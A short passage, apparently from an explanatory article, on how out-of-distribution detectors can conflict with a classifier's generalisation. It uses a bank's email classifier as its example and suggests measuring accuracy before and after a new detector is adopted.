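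The conflict largely disappears for new classes, because none of the classifier's supported labels is right. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* reconciles the two aims by defining the detector's task as finding inputs that the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to. By that definition, the detector should not reject an email that A labels correctly. But the correct decision then depends on the classifier, so a benchmark can't use the same "accept" or "reject" labels for every model.

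Training for detection can also reduce generalisation, though *The Best of Both Worlds* reports that its own method is an exception, which suggests that this loss isn't inevitable. There is little evidence on whether the loss occurs in language models, so a bank that adopts a new detector should measure the classifier's accuracy on emails before and after the change, as well as the share of unsupported requests the detector catches.
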